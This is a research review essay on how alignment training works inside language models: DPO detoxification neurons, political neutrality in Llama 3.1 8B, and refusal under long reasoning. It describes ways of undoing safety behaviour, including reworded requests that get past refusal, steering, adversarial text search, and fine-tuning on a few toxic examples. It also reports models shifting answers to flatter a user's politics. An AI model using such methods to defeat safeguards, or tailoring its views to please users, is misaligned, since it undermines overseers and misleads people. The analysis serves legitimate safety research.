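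Patching the 256 neurons most aligned with the toxicity direction produced 23.9% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. Patching only neurons whose value vectors point to recognizably toxic words produced 19.7% in GPT-2 Medium and less than 2% in each of the others. The earlier explanation, which attributes DPO's effect to these neurons, works best for GPT-2 Medium, the model it was based on, but leaves most of the effect unexplained even there.

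Toxic neurons' estimated share of the toxicity reduction depends on the method. Two earlier versions of the work estimated it from projections onto the probe. *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO* gives 4.9%, and *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* gives 31.8%. By both estimates, other neurons account for most of the reduction.

### Movement in both directions

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how much less each neuron wrote in the toxic direction after training:

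Δᵢ = (mᵢvᵢ before DPO − mᵢvᵢ after DPO) · W / ‖W‖

A positive Δ means the neuron moved away from toxicity. Each model has its own probe, and these probes classified 91 to 96% of held-out comments correctly. Subtracting the probe direction from the final layer also made all four models less toxic, so the direction influences their output.

In GPT-2 Medium, 58.5% of neurons moved away from toxicity, compared with 53.0% in Llama, 52.0% in Mistral and 51.8% in Gemma. The rest moved toward it. Within each layer, these opposing shifts largely cancelled, leaving a small net reduction.

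The opposing quantities here are changes in neurons between the model before DPO and the model after it, whereas the negative heads in GPT-2 Small write against other heads within one model. A neuron that moved toward toxicity may still write against it overall, so the finding does not show that contributions cancel more strongly after DPO than before. Yang and colleagues do not give a cancellation ratio (gross change divided by net change), but it would be about 6 in GPT-2 Medium and 29 in Gemma if every neuron had moved by the same amount.

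Random changes with a very slight drift away from toxicity would also produce an almost even split, even if training balanced nothing. If the changes follow a bell curve, a drift of 0.04 standard deviations gives Gemma's split, and 0.21 gives GPT-2 Medium's. Such a drift would be too small to notice in a single neuron. But if the changes are independent, the drift summed over Gemma's roughly 240,000 MLP neurons would be more than 20 times the typical random total.

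An appendix by Yang and colleagues supports this interpretation. They found a correlation of 0.004 or less in all four models between a neuron's change in activation and its alignment with toxicity, and they call the changes "largely random". However, the sizes of the changes seem to follow a pattern. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, found that DPO changed activations most in neurons that point strongly toward or away from toxicity. These findings can both be true if those neurons' activations change more than others', but not consistently in the direction that reduces toxicity.

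The count of helpful and opposing neurons also depends on treating toxicity as a single direction. Yang and colleagues split it into three directions in GPT-2 Medium, roughly corresponding to strong curse words, milder insults and sexual terms. About 74% of neurons moved toward toxicity along one direction and away from it along another.

### The four neuron groups

Yang and colleagues divided the neurons that moved away from toxicity into four groups, based on whether a neuron's value vector points toward or away from toxicity and whether its average activation was positive or negative before DPO.

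| Group | Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Change that reduces toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP | Toward toxicity | Positive | Activation falls |
| TN | Toward toxicity | Negative | Activation becomes more negative |
| AP | Away from toxicity | Positive | Activation rises |
| AN | Away from toxicity | Negative | Activation rises toward zero |

Neurons in the AN group have value vectors that point away from toxicity, but their negative activations reverse the vectors' direction. These neurons therefore add a little toxicity until their activation rises. The earlier explanation covered only TP neurons.

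In Llama, each group contains about a quarter of the neurons that moved away from toxicity. In Gemma and Mistral, the TP and AN groups are somewhat larger than the other two, which fits a weak tendency for activations to move toward zero. In GPT-2 Medium, where 87% of all MLP neurons have negative average activations, TN and AN make up 90%. One would expect roughly these proportions even if the changes had nothing to do with toxicity.

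Yang and colleagues also point out that toxic-aligned neurons became less active and anti-toxic ones more active, but this follows from how they selected the neurons. Since the value vectors hardly changed, a neuron whose vector points toward toxicity can contribute less to it only if its activation falls. The patching results are better evidence that these groups of neurons matter. The table gives average toxicity scores from a different classifier than the one Lee and colleagues used.

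| Condition | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| TP patched | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| TP and AN patched | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| TP, AN and TN patched | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| All four groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
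| Only opposing neurons patched | 0.853 | 0.536 | 0.686 | 0.611 |

Toxicity fell further with each group added. With all four patched, Llama and Gemma came close to their scores after DPO, and GPT-2 Medium and Mistral scored lower than after DPO. (An appendix gives Mistral's score after DPO as 0.221 instead of 0.191, which does not affect the comparison.)

The Llama results also show that the effect is not proportional to the number of neurons patched. The four groups account for similar shares of the movement along the probe, but adding them one at a time lowered toxicity by 0.008, 0.023, 0.074 and 0.113. The last group accounted for about half of the total reduction. Yang and colleagues report only one order, so this does not show that the last group matters more than the others. It suggests that small shifts do little until enough accumulate, and that losing a quarter of them afterward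 could remove much more than a quarter of the benefit.

### Whether the opposing neurons serve a purpose

The neurons that DPO moved toward toxicity might have a use, as the negative heads in GPT-2 Small do. Patching the four groups tests this by copying DPO's helpful changes into the original model without the opposing ones. If the reduction in toxicity depended on the opposing changes, the patched models should have been clearly more toxic than the DPO-trained models. Two were less toxic, and the other two only slightly more. Patching only the opposing neurons made all four models more toxic than before training.

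For toxicity, the opposing changes therefore look like a by-product of adjusting many neurons at once. They might still help the model write well. Patching the four groups lowered Llama's F1 score, which measures word overlap with real Wikipedia text, from 0.225 to 0.207, whereas DPO lowered it only to 0.221. But patching only the opposing neurons lowered it further, to 0.184, which would be odd if their changes preserved quality. Both drops may come from patching itself, because a neuron held at its average no longer responds to the text. Patching both sets of neurons together would help separate these explanations, but Yang and colleagues do not report that test.

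Poorer text can also make a model look less toxic than it is. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) describes models that gave almost no unsafe responses after a different detoxification method, but whose output was almost entirely repetition. This is unlikely to explain the patching results, because patching the opposing neurons made the text both worse and more toxic.

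Yang and colleagues also reduced toxicity without using DPO or its activations. They selected the 55% of neurons in each group most aligned with the probe and changed their activations by 1% in whichever direction reduces toxicity. Llama's toxicity score fell to 0.241, the same as after DPO, although its F1 score dropped to 0.196. This reduction involved no deliberate opposition, and it shows that tiny changes can have a large effect if they all push the same way. But the effect is not simply proportional to the size of the change, since a 5% change to half of the neurons reduced toxicity less, to 0.299.

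### Whether small disruptions bring toxicity back

Yang and colleagues based their warning about small disruptions on the way DPO spreads small changes across many neurons. They report an average shift in activation of 0.66% in Llama and 16.7% in Mistral, so a 5% error in every Llama neuron would be several times larger than the change from training. But independent errors mostly average out over so many neurons. If all neurons contribute equally and those averages are relative changes, such errors would typically alter the neurons' total contribution by about a fifth of DPO's effect in Llama and 1% in Mistral, and they would be as likely to reduce toxicity as to increase it.

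Experiments on refusal support the same conclusion. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) moved the weights of aligned models in random directions and found a surrounding region, called a safety basin, in which the models stayed as safe as before. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes safety as collapsing abruptly beyond the edges of such basins. According to *AsFT* (2025), the basin is much narrower in the direction of harmful fine-tuning than in the direction alignment training moved the weights. The effect of a change to the weights therefore depends on its direction as well as its size, and a small random change is usually harmless.

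Larger random changes do weaken refusal. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, added noise to all the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured how often it complied with harmful requests. Compliance rose from 10.7% to 14.7% at the lowest noise level and 16.7% at the highest. At the highest level, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, had risen from 8.3 to 20.8, so the noise had damaged much more than refusal. The share of answers that a second safety classifier rated unsafe rose more steeply, from 8.3% to 22.3%. Noise in the activations weakened refusal further. At a similar perplexity of 22.3, the second classifier rated 62.7% of answers unsafe.

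Rounding the weights to four bits raised compliance to 21.0%, more than the strongest weight noise did, although perplexity rose only to 9.0. Independent random errors may therefore poorly approximate quantization, or at least its effect on refusal. Liu and colleagues did not measure opposing contributions, so their results do not show why rounding raised compliance more.

Sepahvand and colleagues ran the closest test of the warning. They used DPO to make models less toxic and then trained them further. In GPT-2 Medium, DPO had lowered toxicity from 0.513 to 0.224 on prompts from outside the training data. Further training on 1,000 harmless examples raised it only to 0.237, undoing less than 5% of the reduction. Training on just ten toxic examples raised it to 0.357, undoing almost half. This would be expected if unrelated changes largely average out and changes that favor toxicity do not.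 But the harmless examples were a mild test because they came from the same dataset as the preferred answers in the DPO training.

The results for Gemma-2B are less clear. DPO lowered its toxicity from 0.486 to 0.244, and further training with either kind of example raised it to 0.304, undoing about a quarter of the reduction. If these scores are correct, even training on harmless examples can partly reverse the effect of DPO. But the two kinds of example also produced scores identical to three decimal places on a second set of prompts, so a reporting error is possible.

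Sepahvand and colleagues also tried to undo DPO without changing any weights. *MetaSteer* (2026) describes DPO as adding a roughly fixed vector to a model's activations, though it notes that the direction can differ between examples. If one direction accounted for most of the effect, removing it should restore most of the toxicity. Sepahvand and colleagues calculated the average difference between the trained and original models' activations at each layer and projected it out. Toxicity rose to 0.315 in GPT-2 Medium but only to 0.248 in Gemma, so a single direction per layer is at best a partial description of DPO's effect. A more targeted attack, which searched for text that made the trained model's activations resemble the original's, raised toxicity to 0.660 in GPT-2 Medium, well above its level before DPO, but only to 0.269 in Gemma.

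Circuit Breakers, which disrupts the activations behind harmful text, was more fragile than DPO in these tests. The toxicity of GPT-2 Medium trained with it rose from 0.332 to 0.678 after the ten toxic examples. The method that Sepahvand and colleagues propose held up better than DPO, with toxicity rising from 0.206 to 0.294. It trains the model to represent toxic and harmless text similarly, and its changes concentrate on toxic words. Its greater durability would fit the idea that thinly spread changes are easier to undo, but the method also changes the weights more, and either difference could explain the result.

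## Political neutrality in Llama 3.1 8B

Meta released Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, in 2024. The base version continues a text. The Instruct version was trained further to follow instructions, and it usually answers contested political questions by listing arguments from several sides. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared the two versions. In the Instruct model, features that push toward the Republican side nearly cancel features that push toward the Democratic side. These opposing contributions are within one model, unlike the changes during training in the toxicity study, so a cancellation ratio can be calculated from them directly. Tam suggests that a small shift could upset this balance and make the answers partisan, but in Tam's steering experiment, far larger shifts left the Instruct model's text balanced.

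### A direction that separates the parties

Tam had found a partisan direction in an earlier study, *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026). Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress through the Instruct model, recorded the residual stream at each of its 32 layers, and trained a probe at each layer to tell whether a Republican or a Democrat wrote the tweet.

Probes at the earliest layers did little better than chance. At layer 18, a Republican tweet scored higher than a Democratic one in 93.5% of possible pairs. Tam chose this layer because the direction is stable there and enough layers remain for a change to affect the text.

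The probe's weights form a vector ω, and the partisan score of an internal state h is

s = h·ω

Positive scores lie on the Republican side. Republican tweets averaged 0.080 and Democratic tweets −0.086.

### Narrower scores after alignment training

For the comparison, Tam wrote 84 prompts, most of them unfinished sentences such as "Abortion access in America should be". Some were about history or science, and a few had no obvious political content, including one about cooking a steak. Tam ran both models on every prompt and projected their layer 18 states onto ω.

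The base model's scores ranged from −0.500 to 1.253, with a standard deviation of 0.235. The Instruct model's scores ranged only from −0.011 to 0.388, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The texts differed similarly. The base model continued the abortion prompt with "a right, not a privilege" and called Medicare for All a disaster. The Instruct model described both as policy questions and gave arguments for and against abortion access.

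Meta's training between the two versions combined supervised fine-tuning on example answers, rejection sampling (which keeps the best of several sampled answers for training) and DPO. Tam calls all of this reinforcement learning from human feedback and concludes that it compressed the partisan signal.

That conclusion needs some caution because Tam trained the probe only on the Instruct model. As Tam acknowledges, the direction may not represent partisanship in the base model, so that model's wider spread of scores may not reflect a wider spread of political positions.

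The prompt format could also explain part of the difference. The Instruct model's answers restart the sentence instead of continuing it, which suggests that Tam used the chat format, where every prompt ends with the same marker. If Tam read the scores at that marker, they would vary less between prompts, whatever the topic. This would also fit Tam's finding that the 84 prompts activated only 244 different features in the Instruct model, compared with 706 in the base model.

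### The cancellation ratio

To find out what makes up the Instruct model's scores, Tam trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer 18 states of the tweets. It approximates each state as a constant vector b plus 64 active features, each with a strength zᵢ and a direction dᵢ. The score then splits into

s = b·ω + Σ zᵢ(dᵢ·ω) + ε·ω

where ε is the part of the state that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Averaged over the 84 prompts, the parts were as follows.

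| Part of the score | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Constant (decoder bias) | 0.114 |
| About 34 features pushing toward the Republican side | +0.232 |
| About 30 features pushing toward the Democratic side | −0.191 |
| Error | 0.013 |
| Total (rounded by Tam) | 0.169 |

The features leave a net of 0.041, so their cancellation ratio is

κ = (0.232 + 0.191) / 0.041 ≈ 10

According to the formula for lopsided damage, weakening the Republican side by 18% would reduce the features' net contribution to zero. Independent errors would matter much less. If all 64 features contributed equally, 5% errors in each would typically change the net by about 6%. Counting the constant and error terms as contributions lowers the ratio for the whole score to about 3.

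A ratio of 10 is also unsurprising for 64 features. If they all contributed equally and each had a random sign, the ratio would typically be about 8. The near-cancellation therefore isn't evidence that training produced a balance between the parties. Tam decomposed only the Instruct model's scores, so the base model's features may cancel just as much.

The ratio also means something different here than for refusal, where a small net is a danger. A small net would be the desired result for neutrality, and a perfectly even score would have an infinite ratio. A better measure of fragility is how far the score can move before the text becomes partisan. The Instruct model wrote balanced text across a range of about 0.4, so losing the features' entire net of 0.041 would move the score by only about a tenth of that range.

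### Why the remaining lean reflects style

The Instruct model's average score of 0.169 is higher than the Republican tweets' average, yet Tam found no rightward lean in the model's answers. The largest part of the score is the constant, which is the same for every prompt and so doesn't indicate the model's position on any topic.

Tam attributes the constant to the average position of the tweets used to train the autoencoder. This cannot be quite right if all the scores are on the same scale, because the average tweet must score between −0.086 and 0.080, while the constant contributes 0.114. An autoencoder learns its constant during training, so the constant need not equal the average of the data.

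Most of the features' net contribution comes from Feature 32143, which was the largest contributor on 83 of the 84 prompts. Tam found that the tweets that activate it most strongly ranged in topic from border security to civil rights, but shared a format of numbered points, cited sources and formal language. Eighteen came from Republicans and two from Democrats. Republicans in the sample used this format more often, and the Instruct model writes in a similar one, so it scores as slightly Republican.

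This one feature accounts for 79% of the features' net. Without it, the net would fall to about 0.008 and the cancellation ratio would rise above 40, though the model's politics would presumably not change. A ratio calculated on this score therefore depends heavily on a feature of writing style.

Tam also identified five features that respond to recognizable political content, such as attacks on the Biden administration or advocacy of progressive laws. All five were inactive in the Instruct model on all 84 prompts. They were only occasionally active in the base model, where one responded to prompts about a healthy breakfast and buying a car as well as prompts about abortion. The opposing contributions in the Instruct model therefore come from other features, many of which may have little to do with policy.

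Tam's finding of neutrality applies to open-ended answers, and a model that is neutral there can still lean when it has to choose between fixed options. Many audits use fixed options, and they often find a lean to the left. For example, *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six leading models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57 to 63% of 1,540 survey questions. Tam argues that such tests leave no room for a balanced answer, so they measure which option a model picks when forced to choose.

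### Steering with single features

Tam worries that a model could infer a user's party from the conversation, and that this might activate slightly different features and disrupt the near-cancellation. If the near-cancellation keeps the text neutral, pushing the internal state toward one party should make the text partisan.

Tam ran such a test for a different purpose, to see whether policy features affect what each model writes. Tam tested two policy features, three style features, and the whole partisan direction. For each one, Tam added a vector of strength −6, −3, 0, 3 or 6 to the layer 18 state while the model wrote its answer. With 12 prompts, this gave 360 answers per model.

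At the highest strength, the feature for anti-Biden rhetoric moved the score by 1.46, about 35 times the features' net contribution and six times the Republican side's total contribution. If the near-cancellation mattered, the answers should have changed sides.

When asked to complete a sentence about federal diversity programs, the base model called them "a joke" when Tam added the anti-Biden feature and "a moral imperative" when Tam added the progressive one. The Instruct model described the programs' aims in both cases. Its framing shifted slightly under the progressive feature, where it mentioned historical and systemic barriers, but Tam judged both answers non-partisan.

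The factor of 35 may be too high, because Tam's figures for Feature 32143 are inconsistent. The feature's reported alignment with ω implies that a push of strength 6 would move the score by 0.16, but the steering results show a change of 0.44. If all the steering figures are too large by that ratio, the policy feature still moved the score by about 13 times the net.

So the near-cancellation at layer 18 does not seem to be what keeps the text neutral. Tam similarly concludes that alignment training "severs the causal pathway" from partisan features to the text. If so, the partisan score can change a lot without affecting the answer. This is hard to reconcile with Tam's warning about tipping a delicate balance, since a small shift in the score should then have no effect.

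The evidence for neutral text is weaker than the evidence on scores. Tam presents sample answers and a general description but does not systematically rate how partisan each answer was. The experiment used 12 prompts, some unrelated to politics, so it could miss a small or occasional effect.

### Steering along the whole direction

The earlier study seems to contradict the idea of a severed pathway. Tam pushed the Instruct model's state along the whole partisan direction on 150 prompts and reported clear changes of stance. When pushed toward the Democratic side, the model called Medicare for All "more equitable and effective". When pushed equally hard toward the Republican side, it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed the phrase to a Republican congressman. These pushes were only 15% as long as the state vector. If they changed the model's stance, the path from partisan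 directions to the text cannot be completely severed.

Some effects were not in the expected direction. Pushing the model toward either side produced arguments against repealing Obamacare. On enlarging the Supreme Court, pushing it toward the Democratic side produced a warning attributed to Barack Obama, while pushing it toward the Republican side produced an argument that enlargement would be constitutional.

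Tam also removed the partisan direction, which sets the score along it to zero. The model then described Bernie Sanders in neutral terms but called Medicare for All a step back for patient care. The text can therefore be partisan even when the score is zero, and in the feature experiment it could be neutral despite a large score. This is probably partly because partisanship involves more than one direction. Tam reached the same view after finding that a simple difference between the average Republican and Democratic states separated the parties much less well than the probe did.

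Several differences between the two experiments, including the size of the push, could explain why one changed the model's stance and the other did not. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning in language models, points out that steering strength means little unless it is compared with the size of the residual stream. In that study, a strength of 60 in a Qwen model and 2 in a Llama model gave the same relative push, about 14%. If the stream in Tam's model is similar in size to the one in that Llama model, a strength of 6 would be a push of about 40%. The single-feature pushes would then have been larger than those in the earlier study.

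The direction of the added vectors may matter more. At the same nominal strength, the whole partisan direction moved the score by 12, about eight times as far as the anti-Biden feature did. If the added vectors were equally long, only about an eighth of the feature's vector lay along the partisan direction. The text may change only when the score moves much further than any single feature moved it. If so, neutrality has a wide margin on this score and doesn't depend on a delicate balance.

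Single features can also be poor tools for steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that mainly respond to the input from features that affect the output. The policy features in Tam's experiment changed the base model's text, but they may have lost that influence during alignment training.

The two studies may also have used different prompt formats. In the earlier study, the Instruct model continued unfinished sentences directly, sometimes in the style of a news article or podcast description, while in the later one it replied like an assistant. If the earlier experiment did not use the chat format, the model may have behaved more like its base version, and its stance may have been easier to change. The earlier study's examples also lack unsteered answers, so it is unclear how neutral the model was before steering.

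The later experiment could have settled much of this because it included the whole direction as a control, but Tam reports only how far this control moved the score and shows none of the resulting text.

Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, found a different response when they steered the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, at layer 14 toward conservative answers to political statements. It mostly refused more often, whereas Gemma-2-9B gave steadily more conservative answers. They attribute this to a lack of political features in Llama, since a typical statement activated about seven times as many features in Gemma. If they are right, some of Llama's apparent restraint comes from limited ability. Their result also suggests that disrupting a model's political balance can lead it to refuse rather than become partisan.

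### Whether a user's party tips the answer

Tam altered the model's internal state directly in both studies and gave it no information about the user, so the claim about users needs separate evidence. The first step is plausible, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct correctly identified a tweet's party 64.4% of the time when asked, even though many tweets contained no political signal.

Other models do change their answers when told a user's politics. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave 13 models a short description of a user's political group and asked for an opinion on a news item. All 13 shifted toward the views associated with that group. On a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), the answers Llama-3.3-70B, a larger relative of the model Tam studied, gave to left-leaning and right-leaning users differed by 4.6 points. When the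 user stated an opinion instead, the gap was 10.3 points. Because the instructions asked for an opinion, the study did not test whether a neutral answer stays neutral when a model is told the user's politics.

Among deployed assistants, the effect depends on the system and the topic. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed randomly assigned political identities. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT adapted its position to every kind of user, while Google's Gemma declined to take a position with any of them. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems took the same position with all users.

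A user's party can therefore change a political answer, but neither Fu and colleagues nor Timoneda measured opposing features inside the models. A model could adapt its answers because training rewarded agreeing with users, even if no features inside it balance each other. To test Tam's explanation, researchers would need to reveal a user's party to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct over a conversation and track the layer 18 features and the model's answers. They would also need to show that blocking the change in those features keeps the answers neutral.

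## Refusal when a model reasons at length or the request is reworded

Distribution shift could weaken refusal by activating components that oppose it without activating more of those that support it. Researchers have looked for this inside models when the model reasons at length before answering and when a request is reworded without changing its aim.

### A drop just before the answer

Reasoning models write out their thinking first, and a fixed marker separates the thinking from the answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* uses a probe to follow refusal through this text. The researchers trained the probe on the last layer's state at the final token before the answer, using harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered. For a state h, the probe gives

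refusal score = σ(w·h + b)

where training sets w and b, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The probe classified more than 95% of held-out examples correctly.

The researchers then applied it to every token of the prompt and the thinking. In models that often comply with harmful requests, the score rose gradually, stayed high for most of the thinking, and fell sharply over the last few tokens, at the marker that closes the thinking. They call this drop the refusal cliff. Before the drop, the score was about as high as in better-aligned models of the same family. Phi and Qwen3-Thinking models, which refuse more reliably, showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut the thinking short and made the model answer at once, the drop shrank and the model refused more often.

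The researchers interpret the high score as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But the probe's training data paired refusals only with harmful requests and answers only with harmless ones, so the probe cannot distinguish a decision to refuse from recognition of harm. Its scores during the model's thinking are also less reliable than its final score, because the researchers trained it only on the final token.

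In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated recognizing harm from refusing in Qwen3-4B. They computed one direction from harmful versus harmless requests, and another from harmful requests that the model refused versus ones it answered. While the model was thinking, the first direction still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but refused and answered requests had overlapping scores on the second. So Qwen3-4B recognized harm while thinking, but its internal states did not yet show whether it would refuse. If the same is true of the models with a refusal cliff, the high score before the cliff mostly reflects recognition of harm, and those models may never have settled on refusing.

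### Heads that write against refusal

The closing marker is the same in every conversation, so information about the request has to reach it through attention. To find the heads responsible for the cliff, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* takes what each head adds to the residual stream at that position, aᵢ, and scores it alone:

sᵢ = w·aᵢ + b

The constant b shifts every head's score equally. Without b, a head's score is its signed contribution, as defined at the start, measured along the probe's direction. Most heads contributed little, but a small fraction, scattered across the deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal. The researchers call these refusal suppression heads.

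They then ablated the heads that most strongly suppressed refusal and rescaled the output to keep its normal size. Before the ablation, two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with seven and eight billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 31.2% and 32.0% of plainly harmful requests, and to 38.0% and 19.0% of deceptively worded ones. Ablating 3% of heads brought the share of harmful answers below 10%. Ablating 10% more than doubled the refusal score, but the researchers did not generate answers at that level because removing so many heads can make a model's output collapse.

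Weakening only the components that suppress refusal made refusal stronger. Opposing components would explain this result, but the rival explanations would not. Refusal under long reasoning is therefore a better candidate for this explanation than toxicity or political neutrality.

The researchers did not check whether the ablated models also refused harmless requests, as they might if these heads carry a general tendency to answer. They also report no cancellation ratio, so the components for and against refusal may not nearly cancel. Like the negative heads in GPT-2 Small, these heads write against a behavior, but it is unclear whether their opposition weakens when the support for refusal does.

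The researchers also repaired the models by training them on 700 examples in which the refusal score fell furthest. Harmful answers to plain requests dropped to 3.0% and 5.0%, compared with 1.0% and 2.5% after training on the full set of about 40,000 examples. Accuracy on two tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by no more than one percentage point. This large an improvement from so few examples suggests that the models had kept most of what they needed to refuse. However, the reported comparison does not include 700 randomly chosen examples, so it does not show whether selecting by the size of the drop helped.

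*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) explains the same failure without opposing components. It argues that reasoning models learn to understand a problem and then solve it, and that they often still solve it after their written reasoning has identified a harmful aim. The two explanations are compatible, because the suppression heads could produce this habit.

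### Reasoning can also support refusal

Turning thinking on raised the share of harmful answers in all four Qwen3 models that Yan and colleagues tested. The share rose from 15.4% to 22.9% in the 4-billion-parameter model and from 7.6% to 23.1% in the 32-billion-parameter model.

Yan and colleagues traced part of the difference to heads that support refusal. With thinking off, the prompt contains an empty thinking section, and some heads in Qwen3-4B attend to it when the model produces the first token of its answer. With thinking on, the same heads attend elsewhere. Ablating them lowered the probe's refusal score more than ablating random heads did, but Yan and colleagues did not count actual refusals. Long thinking may therefore weaken refusal by removing support for it, without increasing opposition to it.

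Written reasoning can also protect refusals. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, took 100 harmful requests that the eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model refused and pushed its activations away from refusal. The model complied with 39% of the requests when its original reasoning was left in place and 70% when the reasoning was removed. When the model wrote new reasoning during the push, it complied with 94%. With that new reasoning but no push, it complied with 48%.

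Written reasoning thus acts like another influence on whether the model refuses, and its content determines whether it pushes toward or away from refusal. Yang, Meier and colleagues chose only requests that the model already refused, which probably explains why its reasoning favored refusal. The cliff appeared in tests that also included requests the model answered. The two studies also report different starting behavior for the model. In one, it gave harmful answers to 32% of the requests in a standard test set, while in the other it refused all 100 requests drawn from that set. The studies used different safety classifiers, which may account for some of the gap.

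### What reasoning training changes

Yan and colleagues also fine-tuned eight models on school math problems with worked solutions. In Qwen3-4B, this raised the share of harmful answers by 8.7 percentage points. The heads that support refusal attended to the empty thinking section almost as much as before, with a drop of only 0.8%, but the refusal signal there was weaker. The average refusal score at that position in the later layers fell 44%, from 0.336 to 0.188.

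To find out why, they looked for the MLP neurons that were most active when a model refused. Setting these neurons to zero raised the share of harmful answers by 13.3 points on average and lowered math accuracy by 18.2 points. Setting random neurons to zero lowered the two figures by 2.2 and 7.3 points. Refusal and math therefore seem to share neurons, and training for one can damage the other. A single neuron with two uses can cause this damage even if no component of the model opposes refusal, so the problem is different from opposition between components.

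The increase in harmful answers depended more on the content of the training data than on training as such. When Yan and colleagues replaced the math questions with ones that a model could answer by copying from the text, the average share of harmful answers hardly changed (−0.05 points, compared with +5.27 for the original questions). Training on worked solutions that cut corners raised the share in all eight models, while training on solutions of similar length that did not cut corners lowered it in five.

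### Safety features under a reworded request

Rewording a request gives a more direct test of opposition, because researchers can compare the same feature before and after. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, studied five Gemma, Qwen and Llama models of one to eight billion parameters and made this comparison in four of them, all but the Llama model. They used transcoders, networks that break down what an MLP block computes into many features, few of which are active at once. Each feature f has a direction e_f that it reads from the residual stream and a direction d_f that it writes. An active feature s suppresses f if d_s·e_f is negative, and the total suppression of f is

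γ = Σ |d_s·e_f| a_s

where a_s is the average activation of s and the sum runs over the active suppressors.

For each model, Swain and Dutta selected 50 features that were more active on refused requests than on harmless ones, then ablated them one at a time. Depending on the model, 78% to 100% of these ablations turned at least one refusal into compliance. One reversal is a low threshold, but ablating the most influential feature in each model reversed 54% to 83% of the refusals tested. The dormant refusal features described earlier evidently do not always compensate for the loss of a single feature.

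Swain and Dutta then compared refused requests with reworded versions that asked for the same thing and got past refusal. They ranked features by a score that combines how strongly the input pushes a feature to activate, how strongly the feature is suppressed, and how much it matters for refusal. The changes were clearest in the top-ranked features of the three instruction-tuned models, where suppression rose roughly two- to fourfold and activation fell by up to 80%. In Qwen3-1.7B, for example, one feature's suppression quadrupled while its activation fell from 59.6 to 11.9.

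The pattern was weaker further down the ranking. Of the 30 features reported for these models, 20 became less active and 10 became more active. In Gemma-3-4B-IT, the feature whose ablation eliminated the most refusals became 16% more active after rewording, so rewording does not always suppress the features that matter most for refusal.

Greater suppression also does not prove that suppression caused the fall in activation. A feature's activation depends on its net input, P − γ, where P is everything that pushes the feature up and γ is the suppression. Swain and Dutta measured γ and the activation but not P, so P may have fallen too. In Gemma-2-2B, suppression rose by a factor of 3.2 to 6.6 for all ten features they tested, but activation fell in only three and rose in some. Where activation rose, P must have risen by more than γ. Longer or more elaborate wording may increase both P and γ.

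In a further experiment, Swain and Dutta avoided this problem by leaving the refused requests unchanged and amplifying only the features that suppressed a given safety feature.

| Change while the model answered | Average change in the safety feature's activation | Refusals that became compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressors doubled | −24% | 9% |
| Suppressors multiplied by four | −35% | 18% |
| Suppressors multiplied by eight | −42% | 29% |
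| Random features multiplied by eight | −6% | 5% |

Suppression can therefore break refusal without any change to the request. But multiplying the suppressors by two to four broke only 9 to 18% of refusals, while all of the reworded requests succeeded. Rewording increased the top features by about the same factor, so the suppression of a single feature explains only part of rewording's effect.

The table also allows a rough estimate of the cancellation ratio for a feature's input. Doubling the suppressors subtracts one more γ from the net input. If activation is proportional to the net input, a 24% fall means that the suppressing input γ was about 0.24 times the net and the promoting input P about 1.24 times. The ratio is then about 1.5, so the two inputs were far from cancelling each other. By the same arithmetic, multiplying the suppressors by eight should have silenced a typical feature,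 but average activation fell by less than half. Other components may have compensated, or the average may combine features with very different amounts of suppression.

### Restoring one feature

Restoring one feature usually did not bring refusal back when Swain and Dutta tested 182 reworded requests that Gemma-2-2B had answered. They set one feature at a time to its activation on the original request, and the model refused in only 27 cases (14.8%). Weakening a feature's suppressors on reworded requests also rarely restored refusal. If a narrow balance decided whether the model refuses, restoring one strong supporting feature should have worked more often.

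They conclude that refusal depends on several features together. Removing one can break refusal, but once rewording has disturbed many of them, restoring one is not enough to bring it back. On this view, rewording disrupts features that are all needed for refusal, rather than shifting the balance between two opposing sides. This would also explain why ablating many suppression heads at once worked so much better in the reasoning models.

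However, the restoration test is weaker evidence than the total suggests. It used only Gemma-2-2B, a base model that had no alignment training and often "refuses" by changing the subject or repeating the prompt. Only three of the ten features had become less active on the reworded requests, and restoring these brought refusal back in 10%, 20% and 25% of cases. The highest rate, 30%, came from a feature that had become more active after rewording. If Swain and Dutta used the activations they report for the original requests, "restoring" this feature meant reducing its activation.

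### Recognizing a topic and acting on it

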